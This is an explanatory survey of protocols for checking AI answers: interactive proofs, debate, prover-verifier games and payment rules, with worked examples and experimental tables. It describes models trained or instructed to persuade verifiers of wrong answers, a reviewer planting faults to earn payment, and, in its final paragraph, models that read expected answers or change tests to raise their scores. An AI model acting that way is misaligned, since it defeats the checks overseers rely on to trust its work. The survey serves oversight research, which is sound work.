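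No other single-prover protocol can cover all of PSPACE for every oracle. Suppose the question is whether the expert would reject any of the 2^100 contracts. A machine with little memory can check them one at a time, so the problem is in PSPACE. If the expert would accept them all, an honest prover must be able to convince a verifier who has asked the expert about only a few. But if the expert would reject just one, a dishonest prover could send the same messages, and the verifier would almost certainly not ask about that contract. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) cites a 1994 result that PSPACE and the class of problems with interactive proofs differ with probability 1 when the oracle is random.

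Two debaters can settle the same question with one query. The debater who claims that the expert would reject some contract names that contract, and the judge asks the expert about it. The theorem that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE also relativizes, because the judge only has to evaluate a formula at the end of the game. If the formula includes a few oracle queries, the judge can make them.

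Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) as saying that an interactive-proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. Nobody can write human judgement down as a formula, so a theorem that needs the formula doesn't apply to tasks that depend on it. But the requirement is strict, because a relativizing protocol has to work for every oracle, including a completely random one, and human judgement is not random.

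### The limit for a single prover

Barbara and colleagues show that a verifier also cannot, in general, check smaller computations with few queries, even when the prover can make every query. For every time limit t, there is a computation that uses a random oracle and takes at most about t steps, which no verifier can check with a number of queries that grows more slowly than t. This holds for interactive protocols as well as single messages, and even for protocols that only have to stop provers with limited computing power. It also holds when the verifier may compute for as long as the original program but must make fewer queries.

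The same reason ruled out soundness for a verifier that reads only part of a file. If the prover claims that an even number of 10,000 judgements are "yes", flipping one judgement makes the claim false, and a verifier that asks for only 20 will almost certainly miss it. To cheat, the prover runs the honest prover's program but gives it the opposite answer whenever it queries the flipped judgement. The program then produces exactly the messages that would have accompanied a true claim. Cryptography does not help, because the cheating prover needs no more computing power than the honest one.

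This argument relies on two sets of judgements that are almost identical but lead to different correct answers. Chen and colleagues study two settings in which no such pair exists. In the first, changing a few judgements doesn't change the computation's output. In the second, the oracle has so much structure that it cannot change in only a few places.

### Robust computations

Chen and colleagues describe the computation as a circuit with ℓ oracle gates, each of which sends one question to the oracle. Running it produces a list of questions and answers,

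Q = ((x₁, y₁), …, (x_ℓ, y_ℓ)).

If no question depends on an earlier answer, the computation is ε-robust when, for every input, changing up to εℓ entries in this list leaves the output the same. With 10,000 judgements and ε = 1 per cent, the output must stay the same after any 100 changes, however they are chosen. A majority vote meets this condition if the winning side always leads by more than 200 votes.

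If later questions depend on earlier answers, changing one answer can replace many later questions. For example, the expert's first answer might determine whether the program reviews the contract under English or French law. Changing that answer changes every later question, but this counts as a single change under the definition. After each change, the computation generates its next questions based on the changed answer and receives the oracle's true answers to them. Only further changes to these answers count towards the limit of εℓ.

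Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgement. People make mistakes, so an output that depended on a handful of judgements would not mean much.

They also want protocols that an actual prover could run. In the original proofs for PSPACE, the prover's running time grows exponentially with the memory the computation uses. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) call this completely impractical in *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE*. In the protocols below, an honest prover needs only polynomial time.

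### Committing to the answers first

The simplest protocol for robust computations uses cryptography and takes a constant number of rounds:

1. The prover runs the computation, puts all ℓ questions to the oracle and records the answers. It commits to the list with a Merkle tree and sends the verifier the short digest.
2. The prover gives a cryptographic proof that it knows a list that matches the digest and fits the computation. With these answers, the computation must ask exactly these questions and reach the claimed output.
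3. The verifier picks about 1/ε random positions in the list. The prover reveals the entries there, along with the hashes that link them to the digest.
4. The verifier puts each revealed question to the oracle. It accepts only if every answer matches.

The proof in step 2 takes the oracle's answers as given, so it doesn't involve the oracle and can use a proof system that Joe Kilian published in 1992. The prover can then lie only by misstating the oracle's answers. If it misstates more than a fraction ε of them, the random checks will probably catch it. If it misstates fewer, the output is still correct because the computation is robust. The prover must commit to its list of answers before it learns which ones will be checked, or it could state those truthfully and misstate the rest.

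Suppose there are 10,000 judgements, ε is 1 per cent, and the verifier makes 459 random checks. If more than 100 answers are false, the chance that every check misses them is below 0.99^459, or about 1 per cent. Chen and colleagues use 2/ε checks, which would be 200 here. These could miss all the false answers about 13 per cent of the time, but the verifier can repeat the protocol to lower that chance. The number of checks does not depend on the length of the computation, so 459 would also be enough for a million judgements. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, debate between two competing models can reduce the number of human judgements even further, to a constant.

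### Soundness without cryptography

A Merkle tree cannot bind a prover with unlimited computing power. For such a prover, Chen and colleagues use an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few positions of a long string. The verifier accepts if the string has a certain property, and almost always rejects if the string differs from every string with that property in more than a fraction ε of its positions.

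Here the string is the true list of questions and answers, and the property is that the computation accepts when it uses this list. If the prover falsely claims that the computation accepts, the computation rejects with the true list. Because the computation is robust, it also rejects with every list that differs from the true one in at most a fraction ε of its entries. The true list is therefore far from every list with the property, and a verifier that reads true entries will almost certainly reject.

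The verifier does not have the list, so it must ask the prover for the entries. It can check each answer with the oracle, but it must also check that the computation asks that question at that position. Otherwise the prover could substitute a more convenient question. If the questions depend only on the input, the prover can show that they are correct with an ordinary interactive proof, because computing them does not involve the oracle.

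If the questions depend on earlier answers, the verifier works backwards through the levels. It checks the questions on the last level with a proof of proximity about the earlier levels, and repeats this until it reaches the first level, whose questions depend only on the input. The prover could exploit the tolerance in these proofs by switching between slightly different lists of earlier answers that are all close to the true one. To prevent this, the prover must start by sending a checksum for each level, long enough that two different lists close to the true one never share a checksum.

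This protocol requires more communication than the cryptographic one. One part of the communication grows with 1/ε and another with εℓ, the number of changes the computation tolerates. The verifier can balance the two by choosing an ε below the largest the computation tolerates, since a computation that tolerates 1,000 changes also tolerates 100. With ℓ = 10,000 judgements, 1/ε and εℓ both equal 100 when ε is 1 per cent.

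### One query to a polynomial

Instead of a robust computation, the last protocol requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial. The proof by Barbara and colleagues doesn't apply to such oracles, because two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere.

For example, suppose the oracle answers every question x with x², and all arithmetic is modulo 101. The computation queries the oracle on 3 and then on 5, so the true answers are 9 and 25.

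1. The prover finds a polynomial that produces the questions, G(i) = 2i + 1, and one that produces the answers, F(i) = (2i + 1)². It commits to both.
2. It proves cryptographically that the computation accepts when question i is G(i) and its answer is F(i).
3. The verifier picks a random number, say 10. The prover reveals G(10) = 21 and F(10) = 37, and proves that these values match its commitments.
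4. The verifier asks the oracle about 21. The answer is 441, which is 37 modulo 101, so the verifier accepts.

To claim that the second answer is 26, the prover would have to commit to a different polynomial, such as 5i² + 2i + 2, which gives 9 and 26. At 10, this polynomial equals 17 instead of 37. The two polynomials agree at only one of the 101 possible points, so a single query almost always exposes the lie. The actual protocol uses a much larger range of numbers, so the chance of missing a lie is negligible.

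The table compares the protocols, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. D is the depth of the circuit, d is the number of levels of questions and n is the length of the input. In the first two rows, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 2^−σ.

| Protocol | Requirement | Oracle queries | Rounds | Sound against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of proximity, questions independent of earlier answers | ε-robust computation | σ/ε | D | any prover |
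| Proof of proximity, d levels of questions | ε-robust computation | σd/ε | dD | any prover |
| Commitment to all answers | ε-robust computation | 1/ε | constant | provers with limited computing power |
| Commitment to polynomials | low-degree oracle | 1 | log n | provers with limited computing power |

None of these protocols pays the prover. They rest on soundness, so a bribe would not get a false claim accepted.

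The one-query protocol is hard to use with a human judge. The verifier must query the oracle at a random point, which usually corresponds to no real question, and Chen and colleagues assume the oracle can answer. They point out that any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial. But the value at a new point is then a weighted sum of all the entries, as with the four contracts, so the verifier would need a trusted party that holds the whole database. A human expert has no opinion about a contract in which a = 5 and b = 3, and deriving one would require the expert's verdict on every possible contract. Chen and colleagues present the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

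### Testing the contract example

The protocols for robust computations do not solve the problem that Chen and colleagues start from, checking a contract in which every passage must be correct. Suppose the contract has 1,000 passages and the expert would reject exactly one. The correct output is "reject", but changing that one judgement turns it into "accept", so the computation is not robust to even a single change. To have a 99 per cent chance of finding the faulty passage through random checks, the verifier would need the expert to read 990 passages.

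Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as taking the majority answer from several people, could make many tasks robust. This protects against honest mistakes scattered over the contract, but a dishonest prover can concentrate its false answers on one passage. If five people judge each of 1,000 passages and all five would reject the faulty one, the prover only has to misstate three of the 5,000 answers. In general, with N passages and m people per passage, it has to misstate just over m/2 of the mN answers. The tolerable fraction ε therefore stays near 1/(2N) however many people the verifier asks. In the example, the verifier would have to check about 3,900 of the 5,000 judgements for a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one of the three lies, which is almost four times the work of having one expert read the whole contract.

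Asking about larger parts of the contract doesn't help either. Suppose each question is whether a group of passages is free of faults. For the computation to be robust, a single faulty passage must affect more than a fraction ε of the answers, so every passage must appear in more than a fraction ε of the groups. The average group then contains more than a fraction ε of the contract, so 1/ε random checks require reading, on average, at least as much text as the whole contract.

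The protocols can handle a weaker requirement, such as telling a contract with no faulty passages from one in which more than 1 per cent are faulty, but the verifier could do this without a prover by having the expert read 459 random passages. A prover is useful when the verifier cannot work out alone which questions to ask the expert. In a long search through a database, for example, each judgement may determine what the program looks at next, while no small group of judgements decides the result. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust and whether their protocols would be efficient in practice.

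They also assume that the verifier has a description of the computation, even if it is too weak to run it. A person has no such description when they ask a model to do something that nobody knows how to specify step by step. Chen and colleagues list this case as another open problem.

### Judges and provers that make mistakes

These protocols treat the oracle's answers as correct by definition. If experts regularly overlook a certain kind of fault, a contract full of such faults passes every check. Debate has the same weakness, and UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input as one of its conditions for success. Measuring how often people err is also difficult. In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asks how anyone could test an assumed human error rate by experiment when many of the questions have no independent source of truth.

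The verifier rejects after a single mismatch, so even occasional random errors can get an honest prover rejected. In the theory, the honest prover puts every question to the oracle, but an AI model could not ask a human expert 10,000 questions without defeating the purpose, so it would have to predict the answers. A model that predicts 99.9 per cent of them correctly would pass 459 checks only about 63 per cent of the time, and one that predicts 99 per cent correctly would pass about 1 per cent of the time.

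The verifier could allow a few mismatches if it made more checks. With 1,200 checks and up to four mismatches allowed, it would accept a prover about 99 per cent of the time if the prover's error rate were 0.1 per cent, and less than 1 per cent of the time if the rate were above 1 per cent.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study a related case in which the verifier is a person who may carry out a check incorrectly. Each additional check lowers the chance of accepting a false claim, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail. They therefore look for review lengths that keep both risks acceptably low. In one example, a conference organiser checks a random requirement of a schedule, such as whether two talks share a room. With J requirements, one check finds an existing conflict with probability at least 1/J. As with the contract, a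 single fault becomes harder to find as the number of requirements grows.

### Paying for a prediction of the verdict

Payments can work with an arbitrary oracle. A verifier that pays for a count by Brier's rule tests only one random candidate, and if the test involves a question for an expert, the verifier asks the expert. It never needs a formula for the expert's judgement, so the protocol relativizes. The two schemes below illustrate how this might work for the contract. Both are unpublished, and nobody appears to have tested them.

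In the first scheme, the verifier asks a model what fraction of the 1,000 passages an expert would reject. The expert then judges one random passage, and the verifier pays the model up to 100 dollars by Brier's rule. A model that can predict the expert's verdicts maximises its expected payment by reporting the true fraction. The expert reads one passage instead of 459, but the incentive is weak. If the expert would reject 30 passages, a model that reports none loses nine cents on average. If the expert would reject only one, it loses a hundredth of a cent. As with counting, a model that examines only a random sample of the passages earns almost the full amount.

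The second scheme uses the half-or-one rule. If the model answers that the expert would accept every passage, it receives 50 dollars. If it instead names a passage as one the expert would reject, the expert reads that passage, and the verifier pays the model 100 dollars if the expert rejects it and nothing otherwise. A wrong answer costs the model 50 dollars however long the contract is, and the expert reads at most one passage.

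The second scheme is consistent with the impossibility result because it provides an incentive rather than soundness. It works only because a single passage can prove that the contract is faulty. If the question were whether the expert would reject an even number of passages, no single passage would prove either answer. The earlier limit for parity would then apply, so a verifier that obtained one judgement could make the prover lose at most a thousandth of the verifier's budget for a wrong answer.

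Neither scheme shows that the contract is good. Both reward the model for predicting the expert's judgement, so in the second one it can earn 100 dollars by naming an unusual but correct clause that the expert would wrongly reject. If it names a real fault that the expert would overlook, it earns nothing. When the model answers that every passage is acceptable, it may simply have searched and found nothing. The model that reviews the contract should not be the one that wrote it, because the writer could plant an obvious fault, report it and collect 100 dollars instead of 50.

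## Trained models as provers

The provers discussed so far already want the payment when the exchange begins, and they know the payment rule when they choose a reply. A language model does not start with this motive. In reinforcement learning, a training program gives each of the model's replies a score, called the reward, and adjusts the model's parameters to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training has usually ended by the time a customer asks a question, so the model receives no reward for its answer.

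Azar and Micali's results would apply to a trained model if it always gave the reply with the highest reward. But training only makes such replies more likely, and only on questions similar to those used in training. What the model learns also depends on what the trainer rewards, such as convincing a verifier, matching an answer already known to be correct, or stating its confidence accurately.

### Why the verifier must commit first

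A model rewarded for convincing a fixed verifier will learn to produce whatever convinces that verifier, true or false. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, therefore train the verifier as well. Their game has two neural networks, a prover and a verifier, and a yes-or-no question. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, and the prover is rewarded when the verifier outputs "yes", whatever the truth. Their rewards align when the correct answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no".

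The result depends on which network fixes its strategy first. Suppose the prover does. The verifier then learns how often each message accompanies a true "yes" and gives "yes" that probability. The prover's loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. If half of all questions have the answer "yes" and the prover always sends the same message, the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 50 per cent and the prover's loss is 0.69. If the messages instead lead the verifier to give "yes" 90 per cent on half of the questions and 10 per cent on the other half, the average loss rises to 1.20. The prover therefore does best by revealing nothing, which Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone".

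If the verifier moves first, it can commit to accepting only messages that it can check. The prover then gains by sending a valid proof whenever one exists. Anil and colleagues prove that, with this order of play, the two networks are in equilibrium exactly when they form a complete and sound proof system. The verifier must also commit before it sees the question, because otherwise it could settle on the correct answer and ignore the prover. If both networks choose at the same time, they can get stuck with a verifier that ignores all messages and a prover that has no reason to send useful ones. In rational proofs the verifier already moves first, since it announces its payment rule before the prover replies.

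In one experiment, the networks had to determine the colour of a small plus sign in an image of 100 red and blue pixels. The verifier could examine only part of the image, and the prover learned to send it the coordinates of the plus. The verifier could have reached high accuracy in training without checking anything, by picking up an accidental feature of the prover's messages that revealed the correct answer. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and trained the prover further against it. They also used an optimiser to search directly for messages that the verifier would accept.

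The frozen verifier still accepted every true claim and rejected at least 99 per cent of false ones. Under the same attacks, a verifier trained with a prover whose objective was always the correct answer accepted every false claim. (The paper's table labels these figures "precision", but its text calls them specificity, the share of false claims rejected. Specificity fits, because a verifier that accepts every true claim cannot have a precision of zero.) The attacks could have missed false proofs that are hard to find, so the test supports soundness without proving it.

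### One model in two roles

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to language models from the GPT-4 family. The models solved grade-school mathematics problems with known answers, and the verifier judged written solutions. Training went through several rounds:

1. A small verifier model learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
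2. A much larger prover model receives an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns one for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models start again from their original parameters.

The researchers also asked people to judge solutions within 45 seconds. A prover trained only to give correct answers reached the highest accuracy, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. The helpful prover's solutions remained as easy to judge as the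 original model's, but its accuracy improved only half as much as that of the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

The verifier became harder to fool from round to round. To test it, Kirchner and colleagues trained new attackers with three different rewards, one of which depended only on the verifier's score. Beyond the initial round, none of the attackers learned to exploit a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power within 8,000 training steps. Two of them could still exploit verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power until the fourth round. Training became unstable with still smaller verifiers, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

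The human results are encouraging, but they come from problems that an adult could solve without help. The time limit stood in for a lack of ability, and people might react differently to arguments they could not follow even with unlimited time. In a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed, people found later sneaky solutions harder to judge than earlier ones.

### Separating the answer from the explanation

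The helpful prover had to both find an answer and make it checkable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives these tasks to different models. A solver is first trained only for correctness. A second model, the translator, then rewrites the solver's solution, keeping the same answer, so that a small verifier can check it. The translator also has a sneaky role, in which it receives the correct answer and must argue for a different one.

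Their theorem concerns a game in which the verifier commits first. A combination of translators and verifier is an equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold:

- The translator always keeps the solver's answer.
- The verifier accepts the translation whenever that answer is correct.
- The verifier rejects every solution with a wrong answer, whoever wrote it.

Unlike the earlier theorem of Kirchner and colleagues, this one allows the solver to make mistakes. A faithful translator repeats any mistake the solver makes, and the verifier should reject the result.

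Kim and Lee tested the method on 1,024 grade-school problems, with a solver and translator based on Llama-2-7b and a verifier based on the smaller Qwen2-1.5B.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained in the older game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, and translation reduced accuracy by the equivalent of one problem. The single prover did far worse here than in the OpenAI experiment, where, by Kim and Lee's account, the legible prover reached 60 per cent and the prover trained for correctness reached 80 per cent. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their single prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of its low score. The experiment shows that a translator can preserve accuracy, but it probably exaggerates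 the translator's advantage over the older method.

There is less evidence that the translations are easier to check. The sneaky translator needed more training steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the faithful translator's solutions generally became shorter and better structured. But Kim and Lee ran no tests with people. A translation also need not describe how the solver found its answer, but if the verifier only has to decide whether the answer is correct, a valid argument for it is enough.

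### Letting the verifier ask questions

The provers in these games send a single message. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) study games in which the verifier can ask questions, as in the interactive proofs of complexity theory. They also show that the theorem of Anil and colleagues depends on restricting the strategies allowed, including by requiring that provers never randomise. Without these restrictions, some problems have equilibria that are not valid proof systems and valid proof systems that are not equilibria.

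Hammond and Adam-Day's replacement uses worst-case error instead of average error. Let e₁ be the verifier's highest probability of error on any true claim, and e₀ its highest probability of error on any false claim. The verifier tries to minimise e₁ + e₀, while the prover tries to minimise e₁ − e₀, so the prover does best when the verifier accepts true claims and is wrong about false ones. They show that, for any problem with a valid interactive proof, a prover and verifier form such a proof exactly when the pair is in an approximate equilibrium of this game with the verifier moving first.

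Ordinary training minimises the average error, which can be small even when e₀ is large. If a prover can always fool the verifier about one claim in 10,000, the average error may be only 0.01 per cent, but e₀ is 1. A dishonest prover that can choose its claims will choose one of those. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest training an adversary to look for such claims, though their experiments do not include one.

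In the main experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. Half of the programs were correct solutions to coding problems, and the other half contained a subtle bug that changed a median of seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Questioning one prover, or two that could not communicate with each other, raised accuracy by around 11 per cent over a verifier trained to work alone. With most of the protocols, there were also fewer programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts.

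Part of the gain in accuracy may come from a weak baseline. The original training used only exchanges in which the verifier had judged correctly, and the verifier working alone drifted towards rejecting almost everything. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its verdicts with the correct ones during training, its accuracy rose a great deal, while that of the interactive protocols changed little. The change also reduced the number of programs that the verifier always misjudged under every protocol.

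### A single adviser and a judge

Other experiments leave out the formal proof system and let a model argue in ordinary language. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer and responds to questions from a weaker judge, who then decides. Michael and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to compare with debate. The adviser usually has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so the judge cannot simply trust it.

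Zhang and colleagues summarise several experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which both human and AI judges were less accurate with one such adviser than with two debaters. When people acted as advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured relevant evidence that a debater could have pointed out. But according to Hammond and Adam-Day, Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate, though better than consultancy, offered only a limited benefit over letting the judge decide alone.

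Training the adviser does not seem to help. Arnesen and colleagues, also in 2024, found that training the models to argue made judges more accurate in debate but not in consultancy. One would expect this if an adviser becomes equally persuasive on both sides of a question. Kirchner and colleagues' setup resembles consultancy because their verifier also sees one argument at a time, but they trained the verifier on the prover's latest deceptions, which an untrained judge has not seen.

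In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested more recent models in a similar exchange. The prover gives an answer with supporting claims, and the verifier challenges the weakest part until it accepts or rejects the answer. The table shows how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer unchanged. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam is harder.

| Questions | Prover | Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
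|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 14.9% | 66.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 4.4% | 54.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 25.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.9% | 73.5% |

On the harder questions, Haiku's acceptance was no evidence that an answer was correct. It accepted wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones.

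Zhang and colleagues also instructed Sonnet 4.6 to defend a wrong answer to each of the 198 GPQA questions. Haiku accepted 12 of these answers (6.1 per cent). When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1 per cent), a difference that could be due to chance. Haiku had accepted a larger share of Sonnet's honest mistakes, but those occurred on questions that Sonnet found difficult. A prover instructed to deceive may argue less skilfully than one trained to do so, and these figures do not measure how well a trained prover would do.

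### When the verifier makes mistakes

None of these judges follows a rule that limits how often it accepts a false claim. Zhang and colleagues give such a rule for their fallible human verifiers. Suppose that a false claim passes a correctly executed check with probability at most q, and that the person executes the check correctly with probability at least c. In the worst case, every incorrectly executed check passes. A false claim then passes with probability at most

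q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The verifier starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by q̄ after each passed check. It rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated risk of false acceptance. If the claim is false, the score does not grow on average, whatever the prover says. A standard inequality then implies that the score ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ, even if the verifier bases its questions on earlier answers.

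Zhang and colleagues guarantee that a true claim is accepted after k checks with probability at least (ac)^k if the prover answers each question adequately with probability at least a.

Their example is a claim that two matrices A and B have the product C. A person could check this exactly by multiplying the matrices in full, but that is laborious. Freivalds' shorter check compares A(Br) with Cr for a random vector r of zeros and ones. If the claim is false, the two results differ with probability at least ½. Zhang and colleagues assume that a person multiplies the matrices correctly 93.8 per cent of the time and does each short check correctly about 99 per cent of the time.

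| Method | Greatest risk of accepting a false claim | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five short checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

If false acceptance is limited to 5 per cent and false rejection to 10 per cent, only the short checks qualify. This result depends entirely on the assumed error rates. The full multiplication would also meet both limits if it were somewhat easier to carry out.

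Splitting a task does not help when each check is unlikely to find the error. Suppose the conference schedule from the earlier example has 100 requirements, so that q is 0.99. If the organiser executes each check correctly 90 per cent of the time, q̄ is 0.991, and the schedule must pass 332 checks to reduce the risk to 5 per cent. The guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule is then at most 0.9^332, which is below 10^−15.

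The probability c must also hold against a prover that tries to cause mistakes, for example by giving accurate information in a confusing order. Measuring people's average success rate would not establish this. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested their method with people.

### Proofs for a fixed verifier

If the designers of a proof-checking program have proved it sound, a model cannot learn to make it accept wrong answers. Rewarding a model for convincing such a verifier is then almost the same as rewarding it for being correct. Amit and colleagues (2024) train what they call self-proving models, which give an answer and then prove to a fixed verifier that this particular answer is correct.

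One of their test problems is finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 252 and 105, the answer is 21. A model can prove this by sending the numbers −2 and 5, because

(−2) × 252 + 5 × 105 = 21.

The verifier checks this equation and confirms that 21 divides both 252 and 105. Any common divisor of 252 and 105 also divides the left side of the equation, so it divides 21 and cannot be larger than 21. The same reasoning applies to any answer that passes both checks, so the prover cannot choose numbers that prove a wrong one.

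A model can learn to write such proofs by imitating transcripts that the verifier accepted, or by reinforcement learning with acceptance as the reward. Imitation is useful at the start because the model cannot improve through reinforcement learning if the verifier rejects every attempt, since all attempts then get the same reward. If the verifier is sound, reinforcement learning does not require knowing the correct answers in advance.

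The verifier is guaranteed to reject false claims from every prover, even a model trained to cheat, because soundness is a mathematical property of the verifier and doesn't depend on the prover's training. But the model's ability to prove true claims is guaranteed only on average over some distribution of questions. A model that succeeds on 95 per cent of test questions may fail on most questions of an unfamiliar kind. For those questions, the customer would receive no verified answer, but would not receive a wrong one.

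Chen and colleagues point out that this approach trains models on computations that already have interactive proofs. It cannot check a legal contract, because no one knows how to write a sound verifier for human judgement. Kirchner and colleagues, and Hammond and Adam-Day, therefore use learned models as verifiers, which offer no comparable guarantee.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

If no proof is available, a model can at least report how likely its answer is to be correct. But a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one gives the model no incentive to report this probability accurately. Under this reward, guessing also scores at least as well as admitting ignorance.

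Brier's rule can reward accurate confidence, but it cannot be the whole reward. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the model's stated confidence. The Brier reward −(q − c)² reaches its maximum of 0 when the model deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a confidence of zero. The trainer can prevent this by adding a reward for correctness:

R = c − (q − c)².

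If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term shows that the model earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right, q = p. It then earns p² on average, so it should also choose the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being correct earns an average of 0.64 if the model states 80 per cent and 0.60 if it claims certainty. An answer with a 50 per cent chance earns an average of at most 0.25.

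Damani and colleagues (2025) train language models with a Brier term of this kind in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model gives an answer and reports the probability that it is correct. The trainer must know c to calculate the reward, so the method needs questions with known answers. But in the #SAT protocol, the reported probability is itself the answer, and the verifier can pay for it without knowing the count.

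Calibration is a property of a set of answers. Among the answers to which a well-calibrated model gives 90 per cent confidence, one in ten is wrong, and the customer can't tell which. The stated confidence may also stop matching the error rate when the questions differ from those used in training. Stated confidence can still help a customer decide which answers to check more closely.

### How closely training fits the theory

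A rational prover responds to any difference in expected reward, however small. Training estimates these differences from a limited number of scored replies, so random variation can hide them. Suppose that exactly half of the assignments to a formula with 10 variables satisfy it, so the correct count is 512. With payments between 0 and 1, reporting 512 instead of 513 earns about 0.001 more on one outcome of the verifier's test and about 0.001 less on the other, for an average advantage of about a millionth. Even if the trainer scores both reports on the same tests, it needs about a million tests before the average difference is as large as its typical random error, and about a trillion if the formula has 20 variables.

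A model that learned a general counting method on small formulas might still count correctly on larger ones. But on larger formulas the payment rule would provide almost no incentive to keep the method exact, because a shortcut that was off by one would score nearly as well. A large reward gap is therefore even more important in a protocol for training than in one for a paying customer.

A large gap is not sufficient either, because training can settle on a reply that is better only than the others the model has tried. Suppose that, under the half-or-one rule for satisfiability, a model produces a valid assignment in 30 per cent of its attempts on satisfiable formulas. On those formulas it earns 0.3 on average if it sends an assignment without checking it, and 0.5 if it always answers "unsatisfiable". Training may therefore push it towards answering "unsatisfiable" before it becomes good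 at searching, although a skilled model would earn more by finding assignments.

Kirchner and colleagues met a related problem in practice. Their theorem requires every solution that fits the prover's role to receive a higher reward than every solution that does not. A reward designed to meet this condition worked less well in training. The most effective reward violated it by giving the same penalty to every solution with a below-average verifier score, even a correct one from the helpful prover. They suspect that the first reward led the helpful and sneaky roles to adopt different writing styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to judge correctness. They also note that training neural networks finds only an approximate local equilibrium, which may not be the one the theorem describes. Anil and colleagues had already warned that models might behave unexpectedly if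 deployed before reaching an equilibrium.

The theory also assumes that the prover can influence its payment only through its messages. A model that can run programs may find other ways to raise its score, such as reading the expected answers or changing the test. The effect on measurements can be large. In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete tasks of between 11.3 and over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.
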